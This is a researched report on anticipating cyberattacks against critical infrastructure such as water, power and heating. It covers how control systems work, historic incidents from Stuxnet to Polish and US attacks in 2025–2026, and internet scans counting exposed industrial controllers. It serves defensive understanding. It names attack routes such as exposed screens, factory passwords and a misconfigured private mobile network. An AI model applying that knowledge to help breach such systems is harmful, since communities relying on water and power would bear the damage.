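# Anticipating how new digital technologies can be used to attack critical infrastructure

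## Infrastructure, connected devices and what it means to anticipate an attack

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems that provide a society's essential services, such as electricity, water, heat, transport and communications. Computers now run much of the equipment behind those services, and someone who takes over the computers can sometimes operate the equipment, for example by stopping a pump or tripping a circuit breaker. Government agencies, security researchers and utilities therefore try to foresee how attackers will use new technology, from cheap connected devices to AI models. Starting early matters because a utility may keep a controller for fifteen years, so one bought today may have to withstand attacks that use tools nobody has built yet.

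Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the linked controllers, sensors and operator screens that run an industrial process. A small water pumping station has all these components.

### How a pumping station works

A town of two thousand people might pump water from a well to a tank on a hill and let gravity carry it down to the taps. The pump stands in a locked hut some kilometres from the town hall. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that operates the pump. An engineer has entered two target water levels, called set points, into the PLC. The PLC starts the pump when the water falls to the lower set point and stops it when the water reaches the higher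 one, so nobody needs to be in the hut.

Engineers call this a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its general form as a sensor that takes a measurement, a controller that compares it with a set point, and an actuator that changes the physical process. Here the actuator is the motor; elsewhere it may be a valve or a breaker. Large plants stack these loops, so that the measurement from one determines the set point of another, and the fastest loops repeat within milliseconds.

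People watch and adjust the loop through an operator screen, called a human-machine interface (HMI). The town's operator uses it to see the tank level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and to change the two marks. A utility with many sites adds a central server that collects readings from each at regular intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and sends back new set points. This arrangement is called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). The PLC in each hut still controls the equipment there.

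A PLC works towards whatever set point it holds, and an older one usually cannot tell whether an engineer or an intruder entered it. The operator in the town hall knows the state of the tank only from the screen. The US agencies for environmental protection and cybersecurity, EPA and CISA, report in *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (2024) that pro-Russia hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) got into operator screens at water and wastewater systems that year. The hackers drove pumps and blowers beyond their normal operating range, turned off alarms and changed passwords, which locked the operators out. Staff went back to running the equipment by hand. A town with one pump can do that, but NIST points out that some other processes need faster or steadier responses than people can reliably give.

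### Why anyone connected it

Early control systems ran on specialised hardware, used manufacturers' own communication protocols and had no outside connections. Cheap, widely available office networking equipment later replaced much of this technology. *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (Tang, Marron and colleagues, 2026) describes how, over several decades, some utilities went from operating equipment by hand to automating it on site, and then to controlling it remotely.

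The town has ordinary reasons to do the same. Someone has to know if the tank runs low at night, but the two operators also repair mains and read meters, and the road to the hut is slow in snow. The firm that programmed the PLC has its office in another county and would rather diagnose faults remotely than send someone. It therefore fits a cellular modem, which connects the PLC to the mobile phone network so that the operators and the firm can check it from anywhere. Tang and colleagues list similar motives across the sector: long distances, unattended sites, support outside working hours and access for equipment vendors.

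Security depends on where the connection ends. In a careful installation, the remote user must go through a guarded server, which requires more than a password and logs the visit, before reaching the PLC. In a careless one, the PLC or its screen can be reached directly from the public internet. Researchers call this an exposed device, whether or not its owner knows about it. EPA and CISA often find water utilities' exposed screens using public search platforms, and remote-access software has enabled several Iran-linked campaigns against US water systems, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A utility can also install a one-way alarm, which sends messages but accepts none. This removes most of the danger, but someone has to drive to the site to respond.

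Most water utilities in the United States are small, but larger ones serve most customers. Of the 49,680 community water systems that Tang and colleagues tabulate for 2024, about 81% serve 3,300 people or fewer, and together these supply only about 7.5% of the population served. The 447 largest systems supply nearly half. An attacker who wants many easy targets would therefore look at different utilities from one who wants to affect many people. Not every small system is within reach, because some have no SCADA and run entirely on manual controls.

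### Why old controllers trust whoever reaches them

Many OT devices lack authentication, meaning they don't check who is sending them a command. NIST attributes this partly to hardware. Manufacturers sized the memory and processor for the industrial task, so there may be no room to add password protection or encryption later. The protocols that controllers use to exchange messages also lack authentication. Many are decades old, and a device that uses one will act on a valid command from any sender on its network. This design was reasonable when people had to be inside the building to reach the network.

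Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but operators have been slow to adopt them. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors to find out why, and Help Net Security summarised their answers in *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component itself did. Certain protection messages in electrical systems must arrive within three milliseconds, and operators feared that checking a digital signature would make them late. Others worried that an expired security certificate would cause a device to discard a critical safety message. The interviews don't show how often each reason is decisive, but the worries are reasonable, because the security measure itself might cause the kind of interruption that water and power companies exist to prevent.

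The age of the equipment adds to the problem. OT commonly lasts ten to fifteen years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers. Its software updates need thorough testing and an outage that the owner has to plan days or weeks ahead. A PLC from 2011 may well still be running the town's pump in 2026, exposed to attackers with current tools.

### Vulnerability, threat and risk

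A vulnerability is a flaw or weakness in a system that an attacker could use, and exploitation is its actual use in an attack. The PLC's missing password has been a vulnerability since installation, though attackers may never exploit it. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* includes weak procedures as well as weak software in its definition of a vulnerability, so a contractor's account left open after the contract ended also qualifies. The guide defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, which includes equipment failures and technicians' careless mistakes as well as attacks. Risk combines the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do.

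NIST splits the likelihood of a harmful attack into the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt does harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 in 20 chance of somebody trying to attack the town's station in the coming year, and that 1 attempt in 5 does damage. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 100 chance of a damaging attack that year. The difficulty is in estimating the inputs. An analyst can count past floods to estimate the chance of another, but for an attack has to judge the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target, which the utility can seldom observe.

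Attackers, unlike floods, also react to defences. An adversary who meets a safeguard may wait, pick a less protected victim, commit more resources, or change the weapon or path of attack, which NIST calls threat shifting. An accurate prediction can therefore become wrong once a utility acts on it, because the attacker may change plans in response.

### Listing, imagining, estimating

Anticipating attacks can mean any of three tasks, and evidence that helps with one can be nearly useless for another.

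Listing means writing down what an attacker could use. For the town, the list would include the PLC, the modem, the screen and the contractor's laptop, with the known weaknesses of each. An auditor can check the list for omissions, but new technology makes it grow quickly. *Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security* (2025), published by the UK government, began with a shortlist of 46 technologies whose uses are still largely unrealised and looked for pairs that would create new risks in combination. There were 1,035 possible pairs, too many to assess, so the researchers used the number of Google Scholar results for each pair to help choose eleven to study. They acknowledge that some of these had little literature behind them and that they sometimes had to infer the security risk from papers on other subjects. Counting publications also favours combinations that people already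 write about, which is a drawback for anyone trying to anticipate surprises.

Imagining a new kind of attack means working out how events could combine to produce it. NIST calls such a chain of events a threat scenario, and recommends using scenarios because some weaknesses matter only after an attacker has used others. *Emerging Technologies and Cybersecurity in Critical Information Infrastructure and Industrial Control Systems* (Appayya, Armoogum and Usmani, 2026), a review of 41 sources, describes a change that an inventory of one site would miss. Early attacks on industrial equipment required deep knowledge of a particular process, whereas attackers now increasingly get in through shared suppliers, cloud services and internet-facing devices, and can hit many organisations at once. Suppose the town's contractor also looks after thirty other towns. The town's own list would show the contractor's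 account, but not that thirty-one water supplies depend on the same company's security. Such a scenario can justify calling the contractor tomorrow, even though it doesn't show how probable an attack is.

Estimating means putting a probability on a defined event by a given date, so that the forecast can later be checked. "There is a 30% chance that a cyberattack will cut off water to at least a thousand people in the United States before the end of 2027" is a forecast, even if the number is wrong, while "Water systems are at risk" is too vague to check. The probability also depends on whether the event is an attack on one system or on any system in the country. If each of the 49,680 systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful attack in a year (again an invented figure), the country should expect about fifty a year, but an operator who worked at one system for thirty years would have only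 about a 3% chance of seeing one there. A national agency and a town council could therefore sensibly set very different budgets based on the same estimate.

### What makes an attack new

An attack has a route (the way in), a tool (the software, device or service the attacker uses) and an effect (what happens to the infrastructure's equipment or service). An attack is novel if at least one of these has no recorded precedent in a real incident.

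In the 2024 intrusions at water systems, hacktivists used a familiar route. They got in through exposed screens of the sort that the agencies were already finding with public search platforms, and did the damage with the utilities' own controls. If an AI model had guided them through the same screens, only the tool would have been new. The difference between a new tool and a new route matters for defence. Taking a screen off the public internet closes that route whether or not the attacker has an AI model, but a new route may bypass defences that were adequate the day before.

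NIST observes that more sophisticated adversaries tend towards "the path of least resistance". If that is right, old routes should stay in use for as long as they work, and new ones should appear mainly where defenders have closed the old ones or where a new technology offers an easier one. This expectation needs testing against the record of attacks, which is incomplete because some victims never notice an attack and others never report it. A novel attack may also have been foreseen. Researchers may demonstrate a route in a laboratory years before a criminal uses it, and the first real use is still novel by this definition.

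### Where the evidence comes from

Past attacks are the strongest evidence that a type of attack is possible, but they are a poor guide to what nobody has tried. Internet scans count the devices an outsider could reach, which helps in listing what could be attacked, but they do not show whether anyone intends to attack. Threat modelling produces scenarios by systematically setting out who might attack a system, by what routes and with what result. One form of it starts from the worst consequence and works backwards. Experiments and authorised attacks on real or simulated equipment can show that a scenario works under test conditions, but not whether anyone will attempt it.

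Estimating has weaker support. Statistical scores give the probability that attackers will exploit a known vulnerability within a set period. Anyone can check these scores afterwards, but they cover only catalogued vulnerabilities. In foresight exercises, experts describe several possible futures without claiming that any one will happen, and researchers can now compare the older ones with what happened. Tests of AI models measure what a new tool can do, sometimes before attackers have it. Research on forecasting examines how often people who predict such things are right, and under what conditions they are more accurate.

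## Attacks that have happened, and what was new in each

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found a worm, a self-copying program, on a customer's computers in Iran. Researchers called it Stuxnet and spent months working out its purpose. The worm searched for the PLCs that ran uranium centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant and changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Inspectors' records suggest that Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009. Natanz kept its control network off the internet, but the worm could reach it on USB drives.

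Stuxnet was the first malware recorded physically wrecking industrial equipment, but sabotage through a control system was older. In 2000 a former employee of the firm that had installed a sewage network in Queensland, Australia, used radio equipment to make it spill about 800,000 litres of sewage. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by remote command, and CNN broadcast the video. Three years before Stuxnet was discovered, viewers could see that a computer command could break heavy machinery, but not who would do this, where, or that a worm would carry the command into an unconnected plant. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, which neither government has acknowledged.

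On 23 December 2015 attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They had got in months earlier through emails with malicious attachments. On the day, they used the companies' own control software, and operators watched the cursor move across their screens. Crews restored the supply by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. It was the first blackout publicly confirmed as the work of hackers, but the way they got in was common, and officials had long warned of such an effect. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, said attackers could shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

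A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by disrupting a single transmission substation. This time the malware sent commands to the grid equipment in the equipment's own protocols, so nobody had to operate the controls by hand. Researchers who analyzed the malware named it Industroyer. It did less harm than the older tools used the year before. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

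### Mirai

The next surprise was Mirai, a botnet (a large set of hijacked devices under one operator's control) built from equipment that no utility owned. In the autumn of 2016 it spread through internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) that it took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and reached about 600,000 at its peak.

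Mirai's operators used the infected devices to flood targets with traffic. On 21 October 2016 a flood overwhelmed Dyn, a company that translated website names into the numerical addresses computers use, and many people in the United States and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours. In late November a variant that tried to infect home routers knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. Three young American men who had started out in the business of attacking and protecting *Minecraft* servers wrote Mirai.

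Factory passwords were already a known weakness. In 2010 Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University scanned the internet and reported more than 540,000 devices that still had them. Criminals had built botnets from such devices before, but not at this scale or with this effect on shared services. Even a complete inventory of Dyn's own equipment would not have included the cameras, because they were in other people's homes.

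### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power (CHP) plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, the national team that investigates cyberattacks, concluded that one actor carried out all of them. The team found no aim other than destruction and compared the attacks to arson.

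Each wind or solar farm had a remote-maintenance gateway that anyone on the internet could reach and that required only a password. Companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts at many sites, so one stolen password may have opened several. Much of the equipment behind the gateways still had its factory passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers that grid companies use to monitor and command the sites, and the companies lost contact with the sites. The turbines and panels kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, although the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

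The attackers had been inside the large CHP plant's office network for months. Investigators traced suspicious activity back to March 2025, including password theft and a marked interest in computers with "scada" in their names. In December the attackers tried to spread a wiper, malware that destroys data. Monitoring software on the plant's computers detected and blocked it, and the plant kept supplying heat.

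Most of what happened in Poland had precedents. Attackers had used wipers against Ukrainian power companies in 2015. Operators had also lost contact with working wind farms before. In February 2022, hours before Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on a satellite network cut the remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept running. But the German turbines were not the intended target, whereas the attackers in Poland deliberately targeted many small generating sites at once. Dragos, a US industrial cybersecurity company, called the attack in Poland the first major one on distributed energy, meaning generation spread over many small sites.

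On 8 August 2026, more than seven months after the attacks, CERT Polska disclosed in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* that the attackers had also hit a smaller CHP plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Operators reacted quickly, the outage was short and the heat supply was not interrupted. This came closer to what the attackers presumably wanted than anything else they did in Poland that month.

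The investigators needed more than three months to establish how the attackers had reached the turbine. The attackers had entered the plant's OT through its private access point name (private APN), a closed network that a mobile phone company sells to an organisation for its own SIM cards. Organisations buy private APNs so that equipment such as pumps and substations has no address on the public internet. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route. One cause was a misconfiguration that let any device on the private network communicate with any other. The team surveyed Polish organisations with similar arrangements and found this configuration to be common, and it believes the same is true in other countries.

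CERT Polska's claim is only about real attacks, so a researcher could have described the weakness earlier, but the summary published with the report mentions no such warning. On 30 July 2026, nine days before the Polish disclosure, the FBI and EPA listed private APNs among the ways to protect water equipment, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). A private APN does protect a pump by taking it off the public internet, but a utility that followed this advice without asking its mobile operator whether the devices could reach one another might still have had the Polish plant's weakness.

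The case also fits the expectation that attackers turn to new routes where the old ones are closed, though one campaign can't establish a rule. The attackers entered 30 farms through internet-facing gateways, but at a plant with a private network, they got in through that network, which was meant as a safeguard.

Investigators broadly agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which group was responsible. Poland's investigators found that the servers and routers used in the attack overlapped heavily with those of a group that Western governments tie to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Slovak security firm ESET attributed the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts, and Dragos reached a similar view. The difference matters for forecasting because Sandworm has cut off power before, while the FSB group was known for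 quiet, patient spying. If the FSB group carried out this attack, its decade of restraint was a poor guide to its intentions.

### US controllers and water systems, 2026

The American attacks came with far more warning. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), began breaking into Israeli-made PLCs in the United States. It compromised at least 75 devices. At a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the group displayed anti-Israel messages on the screen. In the same campaign, about 180 households in the west of Ireland went without water for two days. CISA (2023) published a joint advisory with US and Israeli partners on 1 December, within days of the first break-ins.

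The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By 11 March, EPA had reminded water utilities that Iranian-linked actors could exploit exposed devices and had already forced some utilities back to manual operation. On 7 April, the FBI, CISA and several other agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which said that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting PLCs at local governments, water systems and energy companies since at least March, and that a few victims had lost money. The attackers connected to exposed controllers from rented servers, using the manufacturers' own programming software.

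An update on 22 July widened the warning from one manufacturer's products to potentially all PLCs exposed to the internet. At one victim, the FBI, CISA and partners found that the attackers had loaded a program that kept the process running as before but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Shutdown and alarm functions had stopped working elsewhere too, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators being alerted. Malware had already targeted safety controllers in 2017, at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

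Four days after the update, on Sunday 26 July, a wave of attacks began in Minnesota. The mayor of Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, described what happened there in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Staff found the treatment plant down early on Monday morning, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running within about 90 minutes, while the water tower supplied residents. They concluded that someone had hacked the plant only after hearing that at least four other communities had trouble.

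Minnesota's IT agency told The Hacker News (2026) that more than 30 systems in the state were involved, that the effects varied, and that it was still working out how many had been disrupted. Plymouth lost cellular contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency but kept its services going.

The most serious case was in Clayton County, outside Atlanta. Attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pumping station, water pressure fell, and officials told residents to boil their water. Low pressure can make boiling necessary even when the treatment process is untouched, because untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes. The FBI and EPA also recorded flooding among the effects utilities reported. In its alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) described "boil water notices and sustained manual operations" and stressed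 that the attackers were targeting water organisations of every size.

The attacks caused no serious harm. Officials reported no evidence that they had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, rated the Georgia attack "medium" and all the others lower. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* attributes the lack of serious harm to the affected states' quick switch to manual controls and stored water.

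Figures for the size of the wave differ because they count different things. On 30 July the FBI had reports from utilities in at least seven states, and by 10 August officials were citing at least a dozen. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA published guidance with the first federal total on 21 August. According to that guidance, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, CISA had observed malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in July. Those systems were not necessarily breached, and one utility may own several. A state-by-state tally by CSIS, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), lists 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. Because CISA counted targeted systems and CSIS counted attacks, dividing 55 by 100 would not give a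 success rate.

The July wave was new mainly in how many places attackers hit within days. Its routes, tools and effects had nearly all been seen before. Attackers had come through exposed PLCs in 2023, changed passwords to lock out operators in 2024 and cut off a community's water in Ireland. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, that he couldn't recall "this many targets at once with operational impact". Simultaneous attacks are harder to recover from because a town's two operators can handle one broken pump, but if thirty towns have broken pumps on the same day, they all call the state and the same few contractors.

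Shared suppliers may also explain how the wave grew so large. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside firms had set up similar networks for several of the victims, so an attacker who got into one could use the same method on a firm's other customers. Many of the devices were PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA warned that operators, vendors and installers sometimes add these modems without documenting them, so even a well-run utility might not know it had one.

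### A warning that was right and did not prevent the attack

The agencies' warning closely matched the July incidents. They had named the kind of device, the weakness, the sector and the probable attacker months ahead, and they repeated the warning in the same week. However, the FBI traced the incidents to an older Rockwell Automation product line that neither version of the advisory listed among the targeted devices. That hardly matters, because the advice to take every PLC off the internet covered the older models too. The agencies gave no date, place or probability.

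Many utilities did not act on the warning. In *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), the head of Arkansas's rural water association says small towns can't see why Iran would bother with a place of 300 people. Their view is understandable, because any one town's chance of attack in a given year is small, and the warning included no number that would let a town weigh that risk against a leaking main.

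Regulation might have led water utilities to make security fixes that advice had not. In March 2023 EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, a federal appeals court halted the measure, and EPA withdrew it. In July 2026 attackers hit a utility in western Arkansas. Gus Serino, a control-systems consultant and former water engineer, believes the rule would have removed most of the easy targets, which is plausible because the fixes are cheap. Nobody can know whether the Arkansas utility would have made them in time.

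The Philadelphia Inquirer also notes that Indiana, Maryland and New York require cyber risk assessments for water systems by law, and that authorities know of no hacks there in this campaign. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if attackers had picked twelve of the fifty states at random, three particular states would all have escaped about 43% of the time. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is a more persuasive example, because its utilities director had refused for years to connect the water system to the outside world, so attackers could not reach it that way.

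### Who attacked the water systems

The agencies formally attribute the campaign that began in March to an Iranian-affiliated group, but have published no such finding for the July wave. In late July, intelligence agencies judged Iran the likely culprit without calling it certain. By 10 August, people familiar with the matter said the agencies were confident that the IRGC was responsible but were still debating which part of it. One of these people said officials might be reluctant to contradict the president. Donald Trump had blamed "incompetence" in Minnesota (Combs, 2026, *Trump blames 'incompetence', not Iran, for Minnesota water system hack*) and said he didn't think Iran was to blame.

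The two explanations are compatible. Default passwords on exposed controllers are poor practice whoever exploits them, but a hundred systems would not be opened within days unless somebody was trying. Most of the public case for Iran's involvement is that the attacks resemble those of 2023 and the spring, with the same sort of device, the same easy targets and the same kind of victim. This is suggestive, but by July the method was public and anyone could have copied it. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a memo circulated in the water industry mentioned Iran without directly presenting evidence for the Minnesota attacks. Early in its investigation, Minnesota's IT agency could not say whether a single actor was behind all the incidents. The intelligence agencies may well hold better evidence than they have released.

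Accounts conflict even on whether anyone claimed the attacks. McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that neither Iran's government nor its known hacker groups had claimed them, but CSIS describes a CyberAv3ngers statement that presented the attacks as retaliation and a warning to the United States. A claim would prove little, because Iranian groups, according to CSIS, amplify and exaggerate their attacks for effect.

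The motive is even less certain. CSIS argues that the attackers chose easy targets, and that the war has left Iran's state so fragmented that its leaders may never have ordered the attacks. Small Wars Journal infers from the concentration of attacks in Minnesota that the state was chosen deliberately, because it was prominent in an election year and the president had a running quarrel with its Democratic government. The concentration could also have arisen because one installer had many customers in the state, or because Minnesota's government looked harder for attacks than its neighbours did and so counted more of them.

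### What incident records leave out

Braham's officials thought their pump had simply broken down until they heard from other towns. If the attackers had hit only Braham, the town might have restored its backup and recorded a breakdown. Small utilities see failed pumps and dropped connections all the time, and many have nobody who would think to look for an intruder. State officials told McLaughlin that they still have poor visibility into local systems. Intruders who break nothing are even harder to notice. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group they link to China, which has kept hidden access to American infrastructure, apparently for use in a future conflict, and the record includes only the victims who eventually found that access.

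Attackers also destroy evidence. In Poland they reset every gateway at the wind and solar farms, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them, so its account of how the attackers got in there is likely but not certain. It took a national team months to identify the private mobile network as a route. A busier or less skilled team would have recorded the route as unknown, and the next report of it would have been counted as the first. Records therefore probably date new routes too late and miss some altogether.

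Victims and governments also keep quiet about attacks they know of. Public accounts left out the smaller Polish plant from December to August, although investigators were working on it for part of that time. Lee told McLaughlin that he knew of victims outside the water sector in the July wave but did not name them. The FBI's count of seven states was based on the utilities that had reported to it.

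Changes in detection and reporting can look like changes in the threat. As an invented example, suppose attackers get into 200 utilities a year, and staff recognise a quarter of these intrusions as attacks and report half of those. The public record would then contain 25 attacks. If a famous case made staff twice as likely to recognise an attack, the next year's record would contain 50, even though the attackers had done nothing differently. Some of the rise in reports after July 2026 could have this cause, but the published figures are not enough to work out how much.

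The largest gap in the record is attacks that failed or that someone planned and dropped. A few failures in the Polish case came to light as part of a larger investigation. At some farms the operator screens did not have the default password, and the attackers tried to guess it, failed and left those machines undamaged. Elsewhere they broke off a sequence of attacks when one device resisted. If attackers get no further than that at any site, they leave only a few failed logins in a file that nobody reads. A planner who considers a water system and chooses an easier target leaves no trace at all. Without records of failed attacks, a researcher can't calculate how often attacks succeed or say which defences stopped them.

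## Scans of the internet for exposed devices

The attackers who disrupted US water systems in July 2026 often got in through controllers that anyone could connect to over the internet. Researchers scan for such controllers, and several companies keep searchable records of them. These records show in advance where attacks through exposed devices could occur.

### How a scan works

Most of the internet still uses an addressing scheme with about 4.3 billion possible addresses, few enough for one fast computer to send a short message to all of them within hours. The scanner then sends a request in a particular industrial protocol to the addresses that replied. A controller that uses the protocol answers, often giving its maker, model and software version, because engineers' tools need those details. The scanning company compares the answer with known replies and stores the result with the date,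 the network and a rough location. For the pumping station in the town of two thousand, the record might show a cellular modem with a certain make of PLC behind it.

A scan avoids most false alarms by counting only hosts (devices with an internet address) that complete the opening exchange of an industrial protocol. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, found that searching for hosts that accept a connection on a port industrial equipment usually uses returned about 23 times as many results as searching for hosts that complete the exchange. The responses can still include bad data and decoys. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2019), in *Industrial Control Systems*, started with about 196,000 responses that the search engine Shodan had collected for three protocols in three weeks. After filtering out bad data and decoys, they were left with about 24,000 devices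 that they judged genuine.

Scans can pick up new technology within days of its release. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Censys, a US scanning company, found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. However, a scanner can't identify a product until someone has written a fingerprint for it, so until then the product stays among the unidentified results.

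### The 2026 count

Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) reports an average of 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, about 4% more than the 129,000 in 2024. The United States had 32% of them, over 40,000, and Turkey came second with fewer than 10,000. About 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has barely changed in two and a half years.

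Europe's share of exposed hosts fell from 36.5% to 32%, while Asia's rose from 22% to 25%. Given the totals, Europe lost roughly 4,000 hosts and Asia gained about 5,000. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) shows that France, Italy and Belgium account for some 85% of the European decline. Censys thinks new EU security rules may have helped but says its data cannot establish that. The Belgian decline looks real, because *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports steep drops there for several protocols, based on separate scans by the security company Bitsight.

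The 4% growth is too small to rely on. In July Cybersecurity Dive reported a preliminary count of 138,000, and in August Censys removed hosts that were probably not industrial devices, which cut the apparent growth from 7% to 4%. Exposed installations of one product that manages heating, lighting and security in buildings rose from about 43,000 in June 2025 to over 62,000 in September, then fell to about 40,000 by March 2026. In *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026), Censys could not explain the swing, which was about four times as large as the two-year rise in the total. The product makes up a large part of the exposed equipment, and much of that has little to do with essential services.

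### Why other counts differ

Other surveys give totals from 179 to nearly 20 million. Umbelino counts the distinct addresses that answer in a month. Mladenov and colleagues used Censys's raw data but applied their own tests. SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots* gives Shodan's total. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, ran its own scan for a single protocol for *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) covers anything the security company classed as related to operational technology. Censys published a higher figure in 2024 than in 2026.

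| Source | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | OT-related devices, 2024 | nearly 20 million |
| Umbelino | Addresses per month, 15 protocols, 2025 | about 180,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | Hosts, 17 protocols, decoys included, January 2025 | about 150,000 |
| Censys | Services, 2024 | over 145,000 |
| Censys | Hosts, early 2026 | about 134,000 |
| SecurityWeek | Shodan's listings, 2025, decoys filtered out | just over 100,000 |
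| Comparitech | Devices, one protocol, suspected decoys removed | 179 |

Some of the gaps are easy to explain. Censys counted services in 2024 and hosts in 2026, so a host that runs two industrial services counts twice in the first figure and once in the second. Comparing the two figures would show a fall of about 8%, but Censys found a rise of 4% when it counted hosts both times. The mistake is easy to make because SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* described the 145,000 services in the 2024 figure as "systems" and a notice to US water utilities called them "devices".

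The lowest and highest counts need more scepticism. Comparitech found 179 hosts using a protocol that Mladenov and colleagues found on about 49,000 apparently real hosts. Comparitech discarded only 132 responses, so decoys can't explain the difference, and its scan probably missed nearly all of the hosts. Palo Alto Networks reports a rise from 6 million devices in 2023 to 20 million in 2024. No other survey shows a similar rise, and the same jump would appear if the scanner had started recognising more products.

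Counts differ even for one maker's controllers in one country in the same week. After the July attacks, Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) counted 2,945 exposed Rockwell hosts in the United States. Forescout (2026), a security company, found 2,844, and Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, found 1,610. Forescout and Cheek both used Shodan but searched it differently.

Cheek, a researcher at the security firm Flare, then estimated how many sites these hosts represent. In a sample of 434 hosts, many had neighbouring addresses and looked alike from outside, including a run of 19 that appeared to be a single site. Grouping the neighbours left 285 apparent sites. At that ratio, Censys's 2,945 hosts would represent about 1,900 sites, though the sample wasn't random. More than a third of the hosts Censys matched worldwide also returned data identifying them as cellular modems,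 with the controller connected behind them. An owner who secures only the controller may leave the modem exposed.

The length of a survey also affects how many devices it finds. Cheek found 1,512 US controllers at one moment and 2,810 over a month. Only 28 of 2,623 identifiable devices had changed address, so most of the difference came from connections that drop and return. Mladenov and colleagues found that a third of the addresses they saw in January 2024 were gone by April, and attributed this to internet providers reassigning addresses. Both explanations may be right, since Cheek studied mostly American mobile connections and the other study covered home and business lines worldwide. In either case, a utility that checks itself once and finds nothing may have exposed devices that a check on another day would find.

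### Decoys among the controllers

Some apparent controllers are honeypots, decoy devices that researchers and security companies put online to record attackers. Mladenov and colleagues looked for three signs of them. Known decoy software has details that no real device would have, such as a preset serial number. Many decoys run on rented servers in data centres, where nobody would install a pump controller. Decoys also tend to offer an implausible range of services, and one group answered as industrial equipment, databases and Bitcoin software at once.

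By these signs, 15% of hosts were suspected decoys in April 2024 and about 25% in January 2025. A third of the suspected decoys in April 2024 were low-confidence cases, and without them the share was about 10%. Earlier surveys that looked for decoys had found between 0.1% and 8%. For one protocol the share was 92%.

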